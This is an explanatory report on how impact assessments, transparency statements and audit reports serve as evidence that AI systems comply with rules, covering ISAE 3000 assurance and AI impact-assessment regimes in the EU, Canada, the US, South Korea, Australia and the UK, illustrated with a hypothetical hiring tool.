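# Impact assessments, transparency statements and audit reports as evidence that AI systems comply with the rules

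## What turns a company's document into evidence?

Many rules on artificial intelligence work by requiring documents. A law may oblige a company to write down whom its system could harm, publish an account of how the system works, or hire an auditor and hand over the auditor's report. A regulator, customer or job applicant who cannot examine the system relies on the document instead. These readers want assurance, which is confidence in a claim that is justified because someone has checked the claim against stated criteria.

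Impact assessments, audits and certificates are all older than AI. Impact assessment has a long history in environmental studies and data protection, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods for judging AI risks. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) traces the legal duty to audit to finance and to American statutes such as the Securities Act of 1933. Certificates come from the testing of manufactured goods.

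Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and puts one sentence about it on its website: "Our hiring tool does not discriminate." An outsider cannot rely on this claim, even if it is true and the company's engineers have good grounds for it. The outsider doesn't know which version of the tool the company means, which groups of applicants it compared, what it would have counted as discrimination, or whether anyone without a stake in the answer checked.

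Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and because interpreting the details takes expertise. A hiring tool is simpler, but the applicant is in much the same position, because she will not see the source code and probably could not understand much of it if she did.

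### The elements of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out a general procedure for accountants to check claims other than past financial accounts. Auditors of large online platforms also use it. Such a check, called an "assurance engagement", requires a subject, three parties, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written conclusion.

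The responsible party is whoever is responsible for what is being examined, in this case the software company. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report, such as a regulator or employers who might buy the tool. The company can be one of the intended users but not the only one, and the auditor cannot be the company or an intended user. However, the standard does not prevent the company from choosing and paying the auditor. The safeguard is a code of ethics that requires accountants to watch for threats to their independence, such as the size of the fee and a long association with the client.

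The subject of an audit needs careful definition. The IAASB separates the "underlying subject matter", here how the tool treats applicants, from the "subject matter information", which is the reported result of measuring it. In an attestation engagement, the company or someone else other than the auditor does the measuring and the auditor checks the result; in a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Someone also has to set the scope. If the company asks for an audit of the tool only as employers use it for warehouse jobs, and doesn't disclose worse results for office jobs, the auditor can do everything correctly and readers can still be badly misinformed. The IAASB suggests that practitioners consider this sort of omission before they accept the work.

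Criteria are the benchmarks for the judgment, and "does not discriminate" is not one. Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results. The same tool can meet one criterion and fail another, even when both calculations are correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 180 of the women to an interview. If the criterion is that women's pass rate must be at least 80 percent of men's, the tool meets it, since 18 percent is nine-tenths of 20 percent. Suppose also that 250 of the men and 400 of the women could do the job well, and that the tool passes 150 of those men and 160 of those women. A capable man then has a 60 percent chance of an interview and a capable woman a 40 percent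 chance. If the 80 percent threshold is applied to capable applicants only, the tool fails, because the women's pass rate is 67 percent of the men's.

Both criteria would also be incomplete for a reader who cares about age or disability. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an everyday example. A standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord, but not of its heating element, cannot give anyone confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

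Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more of it may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB offers some rules of thumb for judging reliability, but warns that they have exceptions. Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside, though internal evidence is more reliable when the company's controls over it work. Direct observation by the auditor is more reliable than a secondhand account, and a written record is more reliable than a later oral account. So an auditor who runs the hiring tool on test applications has better evidence than one who asks the engineers how their own tests went. The auditor must also request a letter in which management vouches for the results, but the letter is never sufficient evidence by itself. Much of the evidence about an AI system comes from the company's own records, which is a separate problem.

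The auditor then writes a conclusion. It is unmodified if the claim is correct in all material respects, meaning that any remaining errors are too small to matter to the users. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated matter, and in an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects it. If the auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap is too large for an "except for", the auditor should issue a disclaimer, which states that they give no conclusion. A disclaimer is not a finding for or against the company, but readers may be more likely to mistake it for a favourable finding than an unfavourable one.

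### How much assurance

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the tool meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the tool falls short. Less work can mean examining fewer items, relying more on staff interviews and comparisons of aggregate figures, and doing little or no testing of controls. For the hiring tool, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might rerun a sample of real applications, while one giving limited assurance might ask the team leader why the March figures look odd.

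Limited assurance has to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, but above that minimum it can lie anywhere up to just short of reasonable assurance. Because this level varies, the auditor must summarise the work done, and the summary must also warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The standard also treats criteria that are unsuitable for one level as unsuitable for the other, so a company cannot get around the problem of a vague claim by asking for limited assurance.

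ISAE 3000 is a standard for checking and contains no test of what makes a hiring tool fair. The IAASB has no specialised standard for AI, though it has one for sustainability reports, which takes effect for reporting periods from 15 December 2026, according to FM magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. The March update of the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no AI project. The nearest entry is for gathering information about other specialised subjects, and its only example is the digital tagging of company reports. Auditors of AI systems therefore have to take their criteria from a law, another body's standard or a text written for the particular audit. The IAASB lets them presume that criteria from law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, which seems generous when a law forbids "unfair" outcomes without defining "unfair".

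### Who does the checking

AI auditors and product testers both use the terms first, second and third party, but they define them differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call an audit by the company's own staff first-party, an audit by a contractor second-party, and an audit by someone with no contractual tie to the company third-party. In product testing, according to NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in the sale. A laboratory paid by the manufacturer can therefore be a third party in product testing but a second party in AI auditing.

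The label "audit" can have commercial value. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired two researchers who examined its code and tested the software on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a third-party audit. Critics objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several pymetrics employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired an outside auditor. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of requiring readers of the full report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

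Insiders can also find serious problems. Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that made headlines in 2018. Outsiders with no contract have more credibility than insiders but less access. They can sometimes find problems anyway, as the news organisation ProPublica did when it showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. But they may never see the evidence they need for a firm conclusion, as the IAASB warns about auditors who have no relationship with the company. Readers learn more by asking who paid for an audit, what the auditor could see and who decided what to publish than from whether it is labelled first-, second- or third-party.

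### Three questions about one document

The hiring company now replaces its sentence with a forty-page assessment of the tool. A reader can ask whether the assessment exists, whether it is accurate, and whether the tool is acceptable.

A regulator who checks only that a company's document exists can record a success even when the document is inaccurate and the tool it describes is unacceptable. Suppose the engineers took the document's pass rates from last year's version of the tool, and the company has since put in a new model. The document is then inaccurate about the tool that applicants actually face. If the new model also gives capable women two-thirds of the chance it gives capable men, most people would consider the tool unacceptable, and it may also be illegal.

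An accurate document can also describe an unacceptable tool. If the company corrects its assessment and reports the bad figures, the tool is still as bad as before. ISAE 3000 covers cases where a company correctly describes its own failure to comply. Normally the auditor gives a qualified or adverse conclusion about the compliance itself. But if the terms of the engagement tie the conclusion to the company's statement, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion, because the statement is true, and adds a paragraph that directs readers to the admitted failure. Someone who reads only the conclusion could easily think the company had complied.

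Compliance differs from assurance in the same way. Compliance is whether the company keeps the rule, while assurance is about what other people have grounds to believe about that. Casovan and Güçlütürk, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, also distinguish the two, but they describe assurance as the broader and deeper evaluation. The difference doesn't seem to be one of depth, because a company can obey every rule without giving outsiders any reason to think so, and a thorough audit can give them excellent reason to think that a company is breaking the law. The international vocabulary for product testing allows for such negative findings. According to a note on the definition in NIST's *Conformity Assessment*, the process can end by demonstrating that a product does not meet the requirements.

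If a rule requires only that the company write an assessment, the forty-page assessment satisfies it, whatever the tool does to applicants. But if the rule forbids discrimination, the assessment is at best evidence that the company complies.

### Looking ahead and looking back

Impact assessments are mostly about what a system might do, while audits are mostly about what it has done. The Ada Lovelace Institute places most assessments before a system is in use and most audits after. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise adopts a description of auditing as a structured check of past or present behaviour against standards set beforehand.

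In January, before launch, the company writes an impact assessment of its hiring tool. In it, the company predicts that older applicants may score badly because the tool was trained on data from a young workforce, and promises to test for this every quarter. From March the tool is in use, and the company keeps test results, logs of scores and notes of changes to the model. In June it publishes a transparency statement describing what the tool does and how employers use it, which may or may not be based on those records. The following January an auditor checks whether the quarterly tests took place and what the results were, then writes a report, the only one of these documents not written by the company.

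Real cases are less orderly, because companies sometimes repeat an assessment after launch, and an audit can form part of one. The order still affects what a reader can infer, since evidence about the future is usually less objective than evidence about the past, as the IAASB observes. The Ada Lovelace Institute also notes that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them, so the January prediction does not protect older applicants if the company never runs the tests.

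Audit findings can also go out of date. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation, reduces product testing to four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? The last question is the difficult one for software. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 does not conclude whether a process will keep working after the period under review. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when a key condition fails. An auditor of the hiring tool could tie the report to a single version, so that it would expire when the company installed a new model.

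## What counts as an impact or risk assessment?

Whether the hiring company had to write its forty-page assessment depends on who uses the tool and where. Lawmakers use the terms "impact assessment" and "risk assessment" for documents that have little in common. One is a form in which a public hospital describes how it will use a product it has bought, and another is a social network's yearly report on its effects on elections, public health and much else.

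Four of the main duties come from European Union law. Two are in the 2024 AI Act. Article 9 requires a risk management system from the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers, the organisations that use such a system. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks they pose to society.

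Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the United States, California requires risk assessments under its privacy regulations, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to complete AI impact assessments under a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Colorado passed a law that included an impact assessment but replaced it before it took effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Organisations can also follow a voluntary method, such as ISO/IEC 42005 or HUDERIA. ISO/IEC 42005 is a 2025 guidance standard from the international standards bodies. HUDERIA is from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU.

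| Assessment | Trigger | Author | Contents | Recipient | Published? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Selling a high-risk AI system | Provider | Risks to health, safety and rights; measures; tests | Authorities, on request | No | Provider must reduce risk until the rest is "acceptable" |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | First use of certain high-risk systems | Public bodies and some private deployers | How and how often the system runs, who is affected, risks, oversight, remedies | Market surveillance authority | Summary only, for public authorities | Nothing specified |
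| GDPR, Article 35 | Data processing likely to pose a high risk to people | Controller | Purpose, necessity, risks, safeguards | Regulator, if high risk remains | No duty | Controller must consult the regulator, which can forbid the processing |
| DSA, Article 34 | Designation as a very large platform; then yearly and before critical changes | Platform | Illegal content, rights, elections, security, health, minors | European Commission and national regulator | Yes, with redactions | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation |
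| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal system that makes or supports administrative decisions | Department | 65 risk and 41 mitigation questions | The public | Yes, before use | Stricter duties at higher levels |
| California privacy regulations | Selling personal data, automating significant decisions, other listed uses | Business | Purpose, data, benefits, harms, safeguards | State agency: summary figures, full text on request | No | Stated "goal" of restricting or prohibiting the processing |
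| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Agency | Purpose, data quality, impacts, costs, independent review | Agency officials; OMB on request | No duty | An official accepts the risk, or the agency stops |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Offering products that use high-impact AI | AI business | Effects on fundamental rights | None named | No duty | Nothing specified |
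| Colorado, from 2027 | No impact assessment; automated tools in major decisions trigger other documents | Developer and deployer | Uses, data, known limits; notices; records | Deployers and affected people | Notice of use only | Correction of data and human review |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisation's choice | Organisation | Benefits, harms, misuse, measures | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's own thresholds apply |
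| HUDERIA | Choice of a government or organisation | Whoever runs the project | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | User's choice | User's choice | Mitigation plan |

The organisation responsible for the system writes the assessment in every case. The laws differ far more in what triggers the duty to write one and in what happens when the organisation finds a problem.

### Who has to write one

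Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company that sells such a tool will therefore need an Article 9 risk management system, but the employer that buys it will usually not need an Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment. The Article 27 duty covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of systems that judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance (SpringLex, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). A city council that screens applicants with the tool will have to assess its effect on their rights, while a supermarket chain will not, even if it screens fifty times as many people.

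The supermarket needs a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. It always counts systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as high-risk when the evaluation leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Elsewhere the duty can depend on how much a human contributes to the decision. California's rules on automated decisions, which cover hiring, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. OMB's memorandum applies where the output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Canada's threshold is lower. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect legal rights,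 privileges or interests. An organisation under the Californian or US federal rule, unlike a Canadian department, may be able to avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether that reviewer contributes much to the decision.

The AI Act has a different kind of exemption, which lets a provider conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. This self-written record can remove the need for a longer document. The hiring company could not use this exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

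South Korea's AI Basic Act also treats hiring as a high-impact use, but Article 35 only requires a business to "endeavour" to assess effects on fundamental rights before it offers the product. Businesses have a commercial incentive to do the assessment, because state bodies must give priority to assessed products when they choose what to use.

### What the author has to write down

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and document the process. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, adds findings from monitoring after sale, and adopts measures to address the risks. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.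 For the hiring tool, the January prediction about older applicants is part of the first step. A minimum pass rate for capable older applicants, set before the test, would be a threshold.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. That includes a flaw in the training data, but probably not the danger that a prejudiced manager will overrule the tool's good recommendations.

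Article 27 should catch some of what Article 9 leaves out, because it concerns one organisation's use of the system. The deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

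The deployer draws on information from the provider when it describes the risks, and the article does not require it to run its own tests. If the hiring company has told the council that its tool treats all age groups alike, the council can repeat this claim in its own assessment in good faith. An error by the provider would then appear in both organisations' documents, and a reader might take the second document as confirmation of the first.

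Unlike Article 27, the GDPR requires an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An employer must therefore address whether it needs to score applicants at all, as well as how to do so safely. The controller must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the GDPR, including the lists of processing that does and does not need an assessment.

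California requires the business to weigh benefits against harms. It must state its purpose specifically, and the regulations give "to improve our services" as an example that is too generic. It must then identify the benefits to itself, consumers and the public, and the negative impacts, which can include unlawful discrimination and psychological harm as well as loss of privacy. OMB's list includes an analysis of costs and the results of an independent review.

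The DSA's assessment has the widest scope. A very large platform must examine the spread of illegal content and any effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic debate, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. It must also consider how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising contribute to each. A hiring tool's pass rates can be counted, but there is no agreed measure of how a video feed affects civic debate. It would therefore be hard to write criteria for this effect that meet ISAE 3000's test of reliability.

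Most of these laws list headings and leave the method to the author. The voluntary forms are more useful on method. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, has four parts. The user first analyses the context to decide whether the system needs a full assessment, then plans how to involve the people it may affect, assesses the impacts, and finally writes a mitigation plan. The user rates each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. For example, a wrongly rejected job application might rate low on scale but high on scope if the same fault affects thousands of people.

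ISO/IEC 42005 is closer to a management manual. It gives guidance on when to assess a system, who should approve the result, how to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and how to record benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so strictly speaking an organisation cannot comply with it. The organisation also sets its own thresholds, and neither method gives a numerical limit at which a hiring tool becomes unacceptable.

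### What the EU changed in 2026

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 9 or Article 27 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both shortly before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The obligations for Annex III systems, which include the hiring tool, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these are delays of 16 and 12 months. Article 27 concerns only Annex III systems, so it applies from the December 2027 date. The lawmakers' reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

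According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended rules apply the high-risk requirements to a system sold before the relevant date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the regulation's preamble, selling a single unit before the date is enough to qualify for this exemption. If the hiring company sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged version to private employers for years without an Article 9 process. A significant design change ends the exemption, so companies that often retrain their models would gain little from it, and a company that knows its old model has a defect would have a reason not to change it.

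The amendments to Article 27 are small. Under the 2024 text, the new assessment had to "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already met one of the obligations, and deployers could not be sure how much they had to write twice. The new paragraph 4 lets them cross-refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them across. The new paragraph 5 requires the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit for AI, to offer the same option in the questionnaire it must design for deployers. The amendments do not change the list of deployers, the six required elements or the duty to notify the authority. The Commission says it is preparing guidelines with a template for this assessment.

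Other amendments affect Article 9 less directly. Providers describe their risk management systems in a technical file, which small and medium-sized companies, and a new category of "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 staff, may now complete on a simplified form. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that it can apply instead of requirements such as Article 9. Article 9 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

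### Who sees it, and what follows

Platforms and Canadian departments have to publish their assessments. A platform sends its report to the Commission and its national regulator and must publish it, except for anything confidential, within three months of receiving the yearly audit report. Under Article 27, the deployer sends its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the deployer is a public authority, it also enters a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public. The provider keeps its Article 9 file and hands it over only if an authority requests it.

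California's regulator will receive mostly statistics about risk assessments. Each year a business must report how many assessments it carried out and for which kinds of processing, and a senior executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The first reports, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028. The state's privacy agency or attorney general can also demand the full assessments, and the business must hand them over within 30 days.

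The consequences of an unfavourable assessment vary even more. Under the GDPR, the controller must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing if the assessment indicates that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and can prohibit the processing. This is the strongest response in any of the regimes. But the controller decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. If it overrates them, it can go ahead with a high-risk project without consulting the regulator.

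Article 9 has a similar weakness. The provider may not sell the system unless the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the provider makes that judgment, at least in the first instance, and the Act does not define "acceptable". Article 27 does not require the risk to be acceptable. A council could report serious risks to applicants, describe its complaints procedure, send in the template and start using the tool, though other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, might still prevent its use.

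California's privacy agency softened its rule on processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. A draft prohibited such processing, while the final regulations make restricting or prohibiting it the "goal" of the assessment. OMB's memorandum comes closer to a prohibition. It requires an agency to discontinue a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. However, a responsible official can also sign to accept the risks that the assessment describes.

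A platform that finds a systemic risk must mitigate it. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so or for an inadequate assessment. It has already objected to the quality of an assessment by Temu, an online marketplace. Platforms' assessments will now matter more for AI, because the 2026 regulation makes them the "first point of entry" for examining AI systems built into very large platforms.

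### How Canada turns answers into a level

Of these governments, only Canada calculates the consequence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (version of 28 May 2026) is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system is used, and publishes the second result.

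The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The other 62 points come from the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, appeals and privacy safeguards. The rule for combining the two has a single step:

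- If the mitigation score is below 80 percent of the maximum, the final score equals the raw score.
- If it is 80 percent or more, the final score is the raw score minus 15 percent of itself.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100.

Suppose a department plans a system that helps decide who receives a benefit, and its risk answers earn 98 points. That is 58 percent of 169, which is Level III, "high impact". The department then answers the mitigation questions. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so it needs 62 points. With 61 it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. With 62 it loses 15 percent of its raw score, and 98 points become 83.3:

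58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

The system is now at Level II, "moderate impact", although nothing has changed about the people it affects or what a wrong decision would do to them. Any system with a raw score from 51 to 58 percent can drop from Level III to Level II in the same way. Systems from 76 to 88 percent can drop from Level IV to Level III, and those from 26 to 29 percent can drop from Level II to Level I. A system with the maximum raw score would stay at Level IV, with 85 percent.

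A difference of one level can change who makes the final decision and who must approve the system. The questionnaire supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the 2023 version, a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, and the deputy head, a department's most senior official, must approve the system. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps both differences but would require an assistant deputy minister to approve Level II systems.

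So in this example the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision, because of its own answers about its safeguards. There is a case for this arrangement, since good safeguards reduce harm, a government that wants departments to adopt them has reason to reward them, and 15 percent is a modest reward. The department also has to publish its answers and be ready to produce documents that support them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II, III and IV all have to undergo peer review, so a system that drops from III to II still needs review by outside experts, but one that drops from II to I does not. In the 2024 draft, those experts also review the assessment and its supporting documents.

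The details of the scoring are harder to defend. The measures alone are worth 67 points, so a department could in principle reach 62 without earning any points for consulting anyone. Impact is worth only 52 of the 169 risk points, so a system with the worst possible impact answers and no other risk points would score 31 percent and count as moderate. The Secretariat also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that does not know how its system treats some group of clients will tend to get a lower risk score than one that has found and reported a problem.

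In one typical assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a system that categorises and triages material a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score earned no deduction, so the final score was also 30, which put the system at Level I. At that level, it needed neither peer review nor human involvement in its decisions. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because the Secretariat has revised the questions and the scoring algorithm several times (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

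### Colorado without an impact assessment

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year, and both developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it a few weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The new law eliminates both the assessments and the duty of care (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so older guides that say Colorado requires impact assessments are now wrong.

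The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires disclosures in their place from 1 January 2027. The developer of a tool that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell deployers about material updates. The deployer must notify people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what part the tool played. That person can have factual errors in their data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

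Developers and deployers must each keep, for at least three years, records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version numbers and change logs. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Learning that a tool ranked her, and being able to reach a person who can overrule it, may be worth more to a rejected applicant than an impact assessment she would never have seen. But she learns only about her own case, and a pattern such as a lower pass rate for capable women shows up only when someone compares many cases. The old law would have required deployers to look for such patterns every year. The new law requires developers to disclose the limitations they know of, so a hiring company that has never compared pass rates for men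 and women would not have to disclose a difference between them.

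## What counts as a transparency statement?

Colorado's new law makes the developer of a hiring tool describe the tool's limits to its customers. A transparency statement is public, so anyone can read it. Governments now require such statements from their own agencies and from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that offer generative AI also have to describe their training data. The company that sells the hiring tool belongs to none of these groups as long as the tool only ranks people and doesn't generate anything. The statement it published in June was therefore voluntary, and the company largely chose what to put in it, while a government agency that uses the tool has less choice.

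### Government agencies

Australia requires each agency to publish a single transparency statement, while the UK requires a separate record for each tool. The Australian rule comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025. The policy covers most central departments and agencies but exempts Defence, the intelligence services and government-owned corporate bodies. Some exempt bodies publish statements voluntarily, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements*.

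Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, an agency must set out:

- why it uses AI, or why it does not
- its types of use and areas of work, chosen from a fixed list
- whether the public may deal with AI directly or be significantly affected by it, with a brief overview
- how it monitors its systems and protects staff and the public from harm
- how it complies with the government's AI policy
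- contact details for questions and safety concerns

The fixed list, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*, has seven usage patterns and six domains. An agency with the hiring tool would probably choose the pattern "decision-making and administrative action" and the domain "corporate and enabling", which includes human resources. A job applicant would learn that the agency uses AI for some decision in its back office. The agency does not have to list individual uses, but it must mention significant effects on the public. That requirement should lead it to disclose the tool if it counts applicants as the public and a rejection as a significant effect, though the standard defines neither term.

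Agencies keep a more informative document for internal use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires a register that names each covered use of AI, describes what it does, identifies the person accountable for it and rates its risk before and after safeguards. Agencies send this register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months and can choose to publish a register as well.

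Nobody has to sign an Australian statement. Each agency has an "accountable official" who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and some agencies voluntarily name that person. The Department of Finance, for example, ends its statement with the titles of the two senior officials who authorised it. Agencies must review and update their statements at least once a year, and sooner if they significantly change their approach or if something new makes the statement materially inaccurate. Each statement must show when it was last updated.

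The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is mandatory for government departments and for public bodies that deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. A city council could therefore use the hiring tool without publishing anything under the ATRS, but a ministry probably could not. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools in pilot or full use that significantly influence decisions about members of the public, including tools that only score people as one step in a longer process.

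The record has two tiers. The first is a summary for the general public, with the tool's name, a description of a few sentences and a contact address. The second is for journalists, researchers and other specialists, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which the government last revised in May 2025. The second tier covers:

- who is responsible for the tool and which suppliers helped to build it
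- what the tool is for, what it replaced and which alternatives the body considered
- how staff use its output, how often, and how people can appeal
- the models, their versions and performance, and the data behind them
- the risks, the measures against them, and any impact assessments

The guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) includes a fictional record for a council that allocates about 3,000 school places a year by algorithm. The council measures whether a child's chance of getting a preferred school depends on sex or religion, and reconfigures the model if the measure falls below 0.85. The record gives the criterion, the threshold and the consequence, which is more than most of the impact assessments in the previous section would reveal. But the council set the threshold itself. The guidance lets each body choose its own performance measures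 and asks it to describe "any" fairness testing it has done, so a body that has done none can leave that part nearly empty.

The record identifies a senior responsible owner by job title, in this example the head of the education division. The guidance calls for approval by senior leaders but not for a signature. A central team then checks that the language is plain and the fields are complete, a check that the UK government describes as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". The guidance recommends reviewing records "every few months" but sets no fixed deadline. In some spending requests, departments also have to explain how they are meeting the publication duty, although answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

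### From model cards to legal duties

Frontier developers published documents about their models before any law required it. Researchers first proposed the model card as a short, standard description of what a trained model is for and how well it performs. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and can run to hundreds of pages. Voluntary disclosure has not grown steadily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers' average score in the annual index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

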